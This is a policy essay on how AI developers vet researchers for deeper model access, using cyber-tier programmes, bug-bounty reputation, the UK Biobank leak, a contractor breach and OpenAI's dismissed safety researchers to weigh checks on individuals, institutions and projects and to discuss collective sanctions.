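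This seems a better balance for assessments meant to find problems the developer has missed. A narrow project protects more secrets, but it also determines where the evaluators look. If a serious flaw lies just outside the agreed training run, even a vetted and well-supervised team may never see it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that controls on people, such as vetting and escorts, also take up staff time and slow the work, although much of this overlaps with what a company does for any new employee.

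Nobody yet knows how well the pilot works, because Transluce's team was due to start only in early December. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### What three checks catch

Combining checks can also help when they all look for the same thing, such as bad intent. Suppose that three independent checks each pass 90% of honest applicants and 40% of malicious ones. Requiring all three admits 73% of honest applicants (0.9³) and 6% of malicious ones (0.4³). Requiring any one admits 99.9% of honest applicants (1 − 0.1³) and 78% of malicious ones (1 − 0.6³), the same share as if attackers could try one check three times.

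The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The percentages are again invented.

| Rule | Honest people admitted | Malicious people admitted | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a single check | 8,991 | 4 | 1 in 2,250 |
| Pass all three | 7,283 | 0.6 | 1 in 11,400 |
| Pass any two of three | 9,710 | 3.5 | 1 in 2,760 |
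| Pass any one of three | 9,980 | 7.8 | 1 in 1,270 |

Compared with a single check, requiring all three keeps out about 3.4 more attackers and refuses about 1,700 more honest people, or roughly 500 for each extra attacker kept out. That could be worthwhile for giving out a copy of a dangerous model's weights, but hardly for access to a monitored API.

The last row describes a mistake that a developer could make without noticing. If it runs separate programmes for individuals, institutions and projects that all lead to the same access, a malicious applicant rejected from one programme can try the next. More routes help honest people, but the developer has to share information about refusals between the programmes.

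Requiring applicants to pass any two of the three checks admits more honest people and slightly fewer malicious ones than a single check does. But a two-of-three rule makes sense only when the checks look for the same problem. If one check is for intent and another is for secure storage, good intentions do not make up for an open network.

### When the checks share evidence

The 6% figure depends on the checks being independent, and often they will not be. A professor's letter might vouch for a student's character, confirm that the university supports the work and explain why the project needs a helpful-only model. If all three reviewers rely on that letter, they will tend to reach the same decision. If they always agree, requiring all three passes 90% of honest applicants and 40% of malicious ones, the same as a single check. If the reviewers share all their evidence for half of the applicants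 and none of it for the rest, 23% of malicious applicants get through.

Using different evidence for each check does not fully solve the problem, because some attackers are more likely to pass every check. Suppose one malicious applicant in ten is an insider with a clean record, a real job at a respected laboratory and a plausible study, who passes all three checks. The other nine each have a one-in-three chance of passing each check. On average, each check still passes 40% of malicious applicants. But requiring all three now admits 13% of them, more than twice as many as before. Three-quarters of those admitted are insiders, so the attackers who get through are likely to be the most capable ones.

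A developer can make the checks more independent by using a different source of evidence for each. It could check a person's identity and past conduct, have an outside firm inspect the institution's security, and ask an expert who has not seen the applicant's name to judge the project. Monitoring after approval adds evidence that did not exist at the time of the application, so it may be more useful than another application form.

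### Delay and vetoes

Each extra approval takes time. If three reviews take 20 working days each and happen one after another, the applicant waits 12 weeks, twice the length of Transluce's pilot. Running the reviews at the same time would shorten the wait, but if each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of finishing within 20 days, all three will finish by then only 51% of the time.

Approvals also need updating. The British animal regulator aims to review an application for a new project licence within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex, and allows a further 40 for an amendment. In 2024 it made 905 amendments to project licences, almost two for every new licence it granted. Plans for AI studies could change just as often.

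The regulator issues all three kinds of licence itself, whereas a researcher who wants deeper access to an AI model might need a signature from a university, a security review by the developer and approval from an outside panel. None of these three organisations is responsible for the total delay. A single coordinator and a deadline for each decision would help. If a reviewer missed the deadline, the request could go to someone more senior, which is safer than approving it automatically.

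Every approver also gains a veto. If five approvers each independently passed 90% of honest applicants, only 59% would get through. Some approvers have their own reasons to refuse, such as a university official's fear of blame or a developer's fear of unfavorable findings.

As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, the developer has a conflict of interest. OpenAI decides which Transluce staff can take part and whether they get any access beyond the original terms, and it can ask for redactions before the report is published. Each of these powers can legitimately protect secrets, but together they give the company several chances to weaken an assessment of itself. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge whether the refusals protected security or only spared the company embarrassment.

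## Who can move up to deeper access

Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any extra access, but most researchers who need more apply for a higher tier. By the time they apply, the developer can know how they used the access they already had.

Individuals, institutions and projects build up different records. A person's record includes published findings, credited vulnerability reports and any past violations, and most of it goes with them when they change jobs. An institution's record includes audits, client references and the past work of its staff, and the institution keeps it when the people who earned it leave. A project leaves a plan, logs and a report, which show that one team followed one plan. These can support a later application, but the project's approval will have ended by then.

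The clearest examples of promotion to deeper AI access come from computer security. Anthropic and OpenAI both admit individuals to the lowest tier but, with few exceptions, not to higher ones.

### The cyber tiers

Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026. OpenAI's Daybreak has two, Blue and Red, and OpenAI requires another approval on top of Red for its GPT-6 Cyber model.

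| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |
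| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Agreed in the approval |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations, though some individuals have access as exceptions | Agreed in the approval |

The checks for Defense Access are light, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also attests that its staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will stop working.

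Red Team Access requires much more. The organisation must attest to phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly replacement of keys, accounts on its own web domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. It also needs evidence of its work, which depends on what kind of organisation it is:

- An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, needs proof of a wider security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names its leader and confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also show certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
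- A testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller firm without such proof must have existed for at least a year and have public information about its services. It needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, plus a redacted document or client reference from the past 12 months.
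- A government red team faces similar questions to an in-house one but does not have to prove a wider security programme.

Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee approval.

For Specialized Access, an organisation also needs managed devices with malware protection and a single company login for all its services. It must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target date. In an earlier version of its rules, also from October, Anthropic listed other factors that could affect eligibility, including the laws where the organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or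 police customers. An applicant cannot improve its standing on any of these factors by using a lower tier responsibly.

After approval, an organisation's administrator can add people without a new application. In the top two tiers, those people must belong to the team named in the application. On Anthropic's platform for API customers, every administrator of the account counts towards the limit, so a company with ten administrators has 15 Specialized places left for testers. If a company exceeds its limit, for example because one administrator adds a 76th person where the limit is 75, every workspace in the account loses its access under the programme until the company is back within the limit.

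Organisations can apply directly for Anthropic's Red Team Access without first holding a lower tier. Anthropic gives them any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application. An organisation can lose its access after a violation, but the evidence Anthropic lists for applications does not include conduct on a lower tier, so a year of good conduct on Defense Access does not officially count towards promotion.

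### What individuals miss on Daybreak

The lower tier of Daybreak is also easier to enter. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business identity check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review. Red requires separate approval and a single company login. GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

The gap between the two tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed Blue for defensive work, so the test understates its value to most security teams. But the independent researcher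 from the earlier example needs answers to such requests to measure how much a model helps an attacker.

Individuals also get less from newer models. Blue alone reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. A person with Blue can get reduced refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol if their employer's workspace has Red approval.

OpenAI did not always have this ceiling. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set account-security rules for individuals using the company's most permissive cyber models. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, and OpenAI gave no reason in its guidance.

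### Why individuals face a ceiling

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains Anthropic's caution about direct access by arguing that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can steer the model themselves. A customer who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to misuse the model. This is a good reason for strict checks on anyone who gets direct access, but it does not explain why an individual could not pass those checks.

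Most of the conditions for Red Team Access do not inherently require an organisation.

| Condition | Could someone working alone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in and weekly replacement of keys | Yes. OpenAI already makes individuals use a physical security key |
| Background check | Yes, through an outside firm |
| Certificates, publications and credited vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Accounts on a company web domain | Yes, but anyone can buy a domain, so it proves little |
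| Controlled devices and network limits | Partly. They can lock down a laptop, but they can also unlock it |
| Approval of each test by someone with authority over the systems | Yes, if the owner of the systems gives it |

The best argument for the ceiling is that an organisation can separate the person who uses the model from the person who controls the account and the device. A tester who turns off the network limits on a company laptop may have to explain it to someone. A person working alone sets their own limits and can remove them without anyone else noticing.

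Reviewing organisations also takes less time per person approved. Suppose Anthropic needed 15 hours to review an organisation and three hours to review a person. Approving 75 people would take 15 hours if they all worked for one firm, but 225 hours if they applied separately. Anthropic already has a backlog for Red Team Access, so the time saved may matter a lot, although it doesn't help identify which applicants are safer.

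The case for separating users from controllers is weaker when the organisation is tiny, because the ceiling then depends mostly on whether the applicant has registered a business. A two-person testing firm may have little internal supervision, yet it can apply if it has one recent CVE credit in its own name and attests to the security controls, while an independent researcher with 50 credits cannot apply.

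OpenAI's exceptions suggest that it considers some individuals suitable for Red. But nobody can apply for an exception, so the people who get one are probably those OpenAI already knows. This is close to the "picking winners and losers" that one of its researchers warned against in April. A published route for individuals, with a background check and closer monitoring, would be fairer and probably not much riskier while the model stays behind an API. The ceiling on individuals is easier to justify for copies of weights or tests on power grids.

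### Promotion in bug-bounty programmes

Individuals can move up on bug-bounty platforms, where companies pay outside hackers who report vulnerabilities. A hacker's past reports help decide which programmes they can join.

HackerOne, one of the largest bug bounty platforms, admits hackers to its private programmes by invitation. Its *Invitations* lists three conditions: an established reputation, a non-negative Signal score, and no violations of the code of conduct. Signal measures the quality of a hacker's past reports. An algorithm then selects from people who have made at least one valid report or earned more than 25 points in capture-the-flag contests, hacking exercises on practice systems. Companies can add their own requirements, such as an identity check or a higher score.

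For more sensitive systems, HackerOne offers a programme called Clear to selected hackers who have good results and have followed the code of conduct. They agree to stricter rules, verify their identity and can then take a criminal background check, none of which requires an employer. Under HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, the company may repeat its background investigations for as long as someone remains a member.

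HackerOne's scores are weak evidence of whether a hacker is trustworthy. A hacker could submit excellent reports while keeping a copy of a customer database, and the score would stay high until somebody found out. HackerOne therefore checks conduct separately. There seems to be no public evidence that a high score predicts good conduct.

The score may not be a neutral measure of skill. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which companies had accepted 8,542. When two reports described the same type of weakness in similar words but had different outcomes, the hacker with the higher reputation tended to do better. This could mean that reviewers favour established names. But the reputations came from hackers' public profiles, which may include points earned after the review, or even from the report in question. Two reports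 can also read alike when only one describes a real flaw.

Hackers describe a similar problem. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), nine interviewees said companies ignored or would ignore hackers without a reputation. Since hackers mostly build a reputation by reporting valid bugs, beginners found it hard to start. Five interviewees said reputation brought private invitations. Still, hackers who rated the benefits of bug bounties ranked reputation second from last, so its effect on their careers may be modest.

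Some programmes let newcomers take part before they have a record. Node.js, a widely used software project, requires a Signal score of at least 1.0 from established reporters but lets new ones submit a limited number of reports. HackerOne's practice contests also give newcomers a way to start. An AI developer could let people without a record work on an isolated test system and count their results towards deeper access.

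A developer should still be more cautious than a bug-bounty platform. A company that invites a hacker has agreed to the testing and can limit it to certain systems. Someone who gets access to a model that writes exploits could use the exploits against anyone.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer did count good conduct towards promotion. In the earlier invented example, the entry check admitted 4 malicious people and about 9,790 honest ones. If each attacker misuses the model regularly, and monitoring has a 10% chance of catching them in any month, 28% of attackers (0.9¹²), or 1.1 of the four on average, will still have a clean record after a year. The malicious share falls from one in 2,450 to about one in 8,700, assuming monitoring never wrongly removes an honest user.

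Now suppose that two of the four attackers plan to behave perfectly until they get deeper access. Monitoring cannot catch these two, so an average of 2.6 attackers remain after a year, or about one in 3,800 users. The two who are waiting make up more than three-quarters of that average.

Requiring a clean record therefore helps, but it mostly screens out attackers who are careless or in a hurry. A clean record is also weaker evidence if the lower tier offered little to misuse. Good behavior on Blue, where the model refused 98% of advanced requests, does not show how someone would behave on Red. A record from a tier as open to misuse as the deeper one would be better evidence, but a developer cannot get one without first taking some risk. Short, closely monitored trials of the deeper tier may be the best compromise.

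### Checks that rise with risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for biological AI tools handles promotion differently. Carter and Butchello ask for more evidence as the tool becomes more dangerous, but never require the user to be an organisation. For a full copy of a tool, the checks build up as follows:

| Risk level | Example of a tool | What the user adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Nothing |
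| 2 | A general model of protein or gene sequences, with no laboratory testing | A working email address or phone number, and a link to a relevant institution or group |
| 3 | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity | Stronger proof of identity, evidence of a place in the scientific community, and safety training if available |
| 4 | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested with new laboratory data | A specific project that needs the tool |

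Using a tool through a monitored API lowers the required checks by one level, so a scientist could use a level 4 tool this way after passing the level 3 checks. They would have to provide a project plan only when they need their own copy of the tool.

The framework combines checks on institutions, individuals and projects as the danger rises. The level 2 check is mainly about affiliation. Level 3 adds a closer check on the person, using publications, conference talks or a government ID, and level 4 adds a check on the project. Unlike these steps, Anthropic's step from Defense to Red Team also changes who is allowed to apply.

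Institutions still have an advantage, because employed scientists can more easily supply the evidence for a level 4 project, such as grant documents. Interviewees told Carter and Butchello that they wanted flexible criteria, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions.

Carter and Butchello also point out that companies that make DNA to order are stricter than their framework. For risky sequences, these companies often want proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. The stricter checks make sense because somebody has to store the physical sample safely, which supports the idea that institutions matter most when the user takes something away. The framework is still a proposal, and there is no evidence yet on whether its checks stop misuse.

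### The three applicants apply again

The independent researcher, the doctoral student and the evaluation nonprofit all want to study how much a model could help someone attack software. Testing this properly means letting the model write exploits, so they would need Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red.

The independent researcher can get Defense Access and Blue without much trouble, but cannot apply for deeper access as an individual. They could register a company, but their ten years of vulnerability credits are in their own name, and Anthropic wants a recent one in the firm's name. The alternative for small firms requires two certified testers, so someone working alone would not qualify. If they found a new vulnerability and credited it to the company, they could apply. They would then attest to a background check on themselves and control of their own laptop, and Anthropic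 would learn almost nothing new about the risk.

The doctoral student can also get the lowest tier as an individual. A university can apply for Red Team Access, but Anthropic's evidence requirements suit teams that attack systems professionally. The university's security team might qualify, but it could add the student only if the student belonged to the team named in the application. An academic laboratory that studies AI risk does not clearly fit any of the four categories. A student who gained access through the university would lose it on leaving.

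The evaluation nonprofit has the best chance. Its eight staff are well below the limit of 75, and the route for small testing firms does not require the organisation to hold a security certificate. The nonprofit would need to be at least a year old, have two certified testers and persuade Anthropic that evaluating AI models counts as a testing service. Because the approval covers the organisation's internal security work, it would not automatically end with the four-month study. The nonprofit could begin a second study without applying again, which project approval would not allow.

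### When people change jobs

Records are least useful when people change employers. Anthropic does not extend an approval to an organisation's other accounts, let alone to a former employee's new firm. A tester who moves between approved companies has to wait for the new employer to add them. If the new employer has no approval, the tester may have to apply for Defense Access as an individual, even after three years of careful work on Red Team Access.

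The old firm, by contrast, could keep its approval after losing the skills that earned it. It might have qualified because of two certified testers who then left. Anthropic can review or withdraw access if it sees violations, but its public guidance does not explain what happens when the people behind an application resign.

Developers have the best evidence of how people behaved, because they keep the logs. Anthropic lets applicants download their application and the programme's terms, but these only show what someone promised to do. Another developer would learn much more from a statement that the person had used Red Team Access for three years without a violation. Researcher passports could include such a statement, although the ones described earlier do not record conduct.

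Even individually approved users can lose access because of a provider's mistake. When OpenAI corrected a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and asked people to verify themselves again and apply under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

Bug-bounty hackers have more control over their records. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) analysed 124,172 vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne between 2014 and 2021. Hackers with more credited reports were more likely to link their profiles to other sites, such as LinkedIn, GitHub and the rival platform Bugcrowd, which lets potential employers and other platforms see their work. But only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities that HackerOne handled were public, so outsiders may be unable to see much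 of a hacker's best work.

### Incumbents and junior staff

Organisations that got access early find it easier to keep. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its strongest models so they could secure important software. When Anthropic introduced the three tiers, it moved Glasswing members to Specialized Access without requiring them to apply again for current models. New applicants for that tier must go through a review with the US government that has no target date.

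This may be reasonable, since Anthropic had already vetted the members and had months to observe them. The problem is how organisations got into the group. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the company expanded the group to more than 200 companies and governments. Lobbying favours organisations with contacts at Anthropic and enough staff to spend weeks requesting access.

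Early access can also lead to further access. A security firm with a powerful model should find more vulnerabilities and receive more public credits for them, and Anthropic accepts a recent credit as evidence for Red Team Access. Firms can also use an approval to win customers. The security company Mondoo advertised its acceptance into Anthropic's programme as "a different kind of credential". OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved partners can build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services.

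Partners' products spread some of the benefit: a hospital that buys one may get better patches without needing its own approval. But these products do not help a researcher who needs to study the model itself, because a list of patches reveals little about what the model would do for an attacker.

Junior staff at an approved organisation can get deeper access very quickly. For an in-house red team, Anthropic accepts certificates held by some members or evidence of the team's public work. A new graduate on that team can therefore get Red Team Access in their first week if they pass a background check and use a company device. A small firm that qualified with two certified testers could, in principle, admit 73 other team members who have no certificates.

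This may be reasonable, since junior researchers need a way to learn and an experienced colleague can supervise them more closely than a developer could. But only two people are certified, so the developer is relying on the firm to train and watch the other 73. The developer could ask for more certified staff as the team grows, or let each certified tester supervise only a few beginners.

The graduate also loses Red Team Access if they leave the firm. Suppose they use it carefully for three years and find 20 vulnerabilities, all credited to the firm. If they then leave to work independently, the firm keeps the credits and the approval, while the graduate can apply only for Defense Access. Crediting the individual as well as the firm would give the graduate a record of their own and take little away from the firm.

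## Who answers for a breach

A firm that keeps the credit for a graduate's careful work should presumably also answer for the graduate's mistakes. But when someone breaks the terms of access, the penalty can also affect people elsewhere who had no part in the breach.

Three cases from 2026 show how differently organisations have handled responsibility for breaches. Data from a health database appeared for sale, a group of strangers reportedly used a restricted AI model through a contractor, and an AI developer dismissed three of its safety researchers. Some facts in each case remain unverified or disputed.

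### Three hospitals and UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. It removes names and other identifying details, then lets researchers around the world study the records. Before April 2026 it already checked institutions, individuals and projects. An institution needed a record of genuine health research and had to sign a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement. Researchers needed an affiliation and had to pass background checks. The project had to be health research in the public interest. Since 2024, nearly all researchers had worked on UK Biobank's online platform, and the rules barred them from taking participants' records off it.

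On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank by email that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer the records of individual participants. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. An investigation by UK Biobank (2026) linked the listings to projects at the following hospitals:

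| Hospital | Who was at fault, by the hospital's account | What UK Biobank did |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project and used a colleague's account | Banned the hospital and moved to close its other projects |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Unexplained | Banned both, but may reconsider when the investigation ends |
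| Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project and used a registered researcher's account | Banned the hospital and moved to close its other projects |

UK Biobank also banned the investigators involved. It could not independently verify what the hospitals told it, and it did not know who the sellers were working for, if anyone. An institution facing a ban has some reason to blame a student or a temporary worker, so the hospitals' accounts may be unreliable.

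If these reports are accurate, the two people most at fault had never passed UK Biobank's checks or agreed to its terms, so UK Biobank had no official access to revoke. Only their employers or the law could punish them. The criminal investigations team at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began looking into whether a third party had committed an offence.

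The bans therefore applied to the hospitals, which had promised to keep the data away from unauthorised people. That seems reasonable for Second Xiangya and Tongji. A hospital where unregistered people can use a registered colleague's account has a weakness that probably affects its other projects too. It is less clear how much the registered colleagues were to blame, since lending an account is much worse than failing to notice that someone else has used it.

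The ban on the other two hospitals is harder to defend. The investigator at Chao-Yang contacted the seller, obtained details of the dataset and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the Chao-Yang project had received. UK Biobank's analysts confirmed this and traced the dataset to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the listing also included a screenshot with identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to the Chao-Yang project, and nobody could explain how it got there.

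This is a good reason to suspend access during an inquiry, but it does not establish that either hospital broke the rules. In April, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants in a message on its website that the institutions and individuals were suspended. By June, UK Biobank was calling the measure a ban. A suspension would have protected the data just as well while leaving the question of blame open.

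UK Biobank also had to decide what counted as the institution. Second Xiangya Hospital is part of Central South University, which runs approved projects of its own. UK Biobank banned the hospital and asked the university for assurances that the hospital would comply. This meant that fewer people who might never have met the postgraduate lost access, but at a university whose hospital and laboratories share one legal name, all of them might have lost it.

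### What the other researchers lost

On 23 April, UK Biobank shut its platform to everyone at the British government's request. It ended all running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. The platform was expected back in early May.

It took far longer. Collins later announced a phased return from September, but comments under his notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP*, show users still waiting on 10 September. On 22 October he wrote that an independent security company had found the platform met the security requirements, and that UK Biobank now needed approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. It was still waiting in mid-November, nearly seven months after the shutdown, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces an update for its researchers on 16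 December about the staged reopening.

Researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed or might miss thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones. UK Biobank covered their storage costs and the costs of the analyses it had interrupted, but it could not replace half a year of a doctoral student's time. People hoping to start new projects also had to wait, because UK Biobank stopped taking applications and aimed to reopen them in late 2026.

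The volunteers whose records were on offer had also done nothing wrong. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they were withdrawing from the study, roughly one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Slightly more, 166, had left after earlier press reports about researchers in China using the data. UK Biobank found that people were angriest when they heard the news from the media first.

The shutdown was meant to fix the platform, not to punish anyone. The platform restricted downloads of the original data but did not check what researchers exported as results. UK Biobank knew about this gap, and in 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had such a check. It was developing an automated system, partly because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Its Oversight Committee apologised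 for moving too slowly to police how researchers used the data.

UK Biobank was therefore partly at fault, and its honest users bore many of the consequences. Narrower bans would not have spared them, because the same gap existed for every project on the platform. An AI developer that could not contain a leak at one laboratory without closing the whole programme would also penalise everybody, whether it had chosen to trust individuals, institutions or projects.

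The case also shows that an institution's signature may achieve little when nobody follows it up. Under its older rules, UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data on condition that they deleted it when their projects ended. About 700 had not confirmed the deletion. Most may only have neglected the paperwork, but they had agreed to confirm. UK Biobank now plans to demand confirmation and audit some of the answers. It is also reviewing whether to use penalties more, and Caixin reports that it will examine the identity, qualifications and data management of both researchers and institutions.

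### A contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been regularly using Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, since the day the company announced its limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

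Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor or affected its core systems. Fortune (2026) noted that the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but this came from Bloomberg's reporting on the group rather than from an inquiry.

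Anthropic had trusted the contractor as an institution, and its employees only because they worked there. If the reports are right, the employee was at fault, and so were the forum members who knowingly used a restricted model. The contractor may have supervised its staff badly. Anthropic may share the blame, because it chose the contractor and decided what the contractor's staff could access. Its April statements did not settle who was to blame.

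Anthropic could penalise the contractor by ending its work, and the contractor could dismiss its employee. The other forum members presumably had no agreement with either company, so access terms would not bind them, just as UK Biobank's terms did not bind the postgraduate.

Organisations with legitimate access seem to have lost little, and Anthropic later extended access to many more. Anthropic had much less reason than UK Biobank to close its whole programme, because it believed that its problem was confined to one vendor, whereas UK Biobank's gap affected all its users.

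Outside evaluators may still suffer indirectly. A developer that has had trouble with one contractor could require more of every small organisation that wants to test its models, including those with excellent controls. This caution would be a small burden on the developer, and the evaluators might never learn why their applications took longer.

### OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI's case concerns employees, whom a developer trusts more than almost any outside researcher. On 1 October 2026, the company announced that it had parted ways with three of them. It said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026)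 cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, rejected OpenAI's explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the letter they sent to the company's safety oversight groups, giving their side. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

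Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR reported that he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators investigating the attack.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It called the matter a breach of trust but did not publish what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the case involved serious misconduct, an honest disagreement about what the job allowed, or retaliation.

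In November, OpenAI still chose METR as an embedded assessor, so it did not treat Korbak's conversations with METR as a reason to exclude the organisation. OpenAI penalised individuals but not METR, whereas UK Biobank penalised institutions for what individuals had done.

OpenAI's choice of METR makes sense if METR did nothing wrong. An evaluator that receives a document from its official contact can reasonably assume that the contact has permission to send it. But METR's selection does not show whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI could have had good reasons to value METR's work while objecting to how an employee handled information, or it could have needed a respected evaluator after promising the public outside scrutiny.

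The harm may extend well beyond the three who lost their jobs. They warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong may avoid harmless conversations with evaluators as well as improper ones, which would weaken the assessments. A developer can reduce this problem by writing down what its contacts may share and who can approve sharing anything else. It should also explain the breach to the person accused and let them contest the finding before someone independent of their managers.

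### Why punish a whole group?

A collective sanction penalizes a whole group for what one member did. It may prevent breaches that individual penalties would not, as the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003), though it seems unfair. An outsider may struggle to identify or control a wrongdoer, while the people around that person can do so more easily. Threatening the group gives them a reason to try, even if nobody thinks the other members share the guilt.

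An AI developer is often this kind of outsider. It might trace a leaked transcript to a security firm but not know which tester leaked it, while the firm may be able to find out. Liability theory offers a similar reason for making employers pay for harm their staff cause. A collective sanction, however, also affects colleagues who don't supervise anyone.

If one user's breach closes a whole firm's access, the risk of losing access grows with the number of users. Suppose a firm has 75 approved users, the normal limit for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and each has a 0.2% chance of committing a breach in any year. Suppose also that the developer discovers every breach and then closes the firm's access. If the users' risks are independent, the chance that all 75 lose access within a year is 1 − 0.998⁷⁵, or 14%. A user who would never break the rules faces almost the same risk, because nearly all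 of it comes from the other 74.

| Approved users | Chance that all lose access within a year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 4.9% | 14% |
| 75 | 14% | 36% |

These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has no published rule that a single breach closes an organisation's access.

A rule this strict would penalise large organisations even if their staff were as careful as anyone else's. The eight-person evaluation nonprofit from the earlier example would face a 1.6% risk. A large firm could reduce its risk by giving fewer people access, which might be sensible if many of them rarely use the model, but it might also leave out junior staff, who need the experience.

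### Supervision or concealment

A collective sanction gives the head of a team a strong reason to supervise. If the head of the 75-person firm could halve each person's risk to 0.1%, the firm's chance of losing access would fall from 14% to about 7%. On average, five fewer people a year would lose access. If the developer penalised only the person responsible, the same effort would prevent one person from losing access about every 13 years, so the head of the firm would have far less reason to pay for training and secure laptops.

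An ordinary tester has much less reason to act. If a tester watched four close colleagues so well that none of them ever committed a breach, the firm's risk would fall only from about 14% to 13%, and the tester might lose their friendship. Levinson's argument is therefore most convincing for small teams that work closely together, and for managers with real authority. It cannot justify what happened to UK Biobank's other users, because a researcher in Manchester had no means of supervising a postgraduate at a hospital in China.

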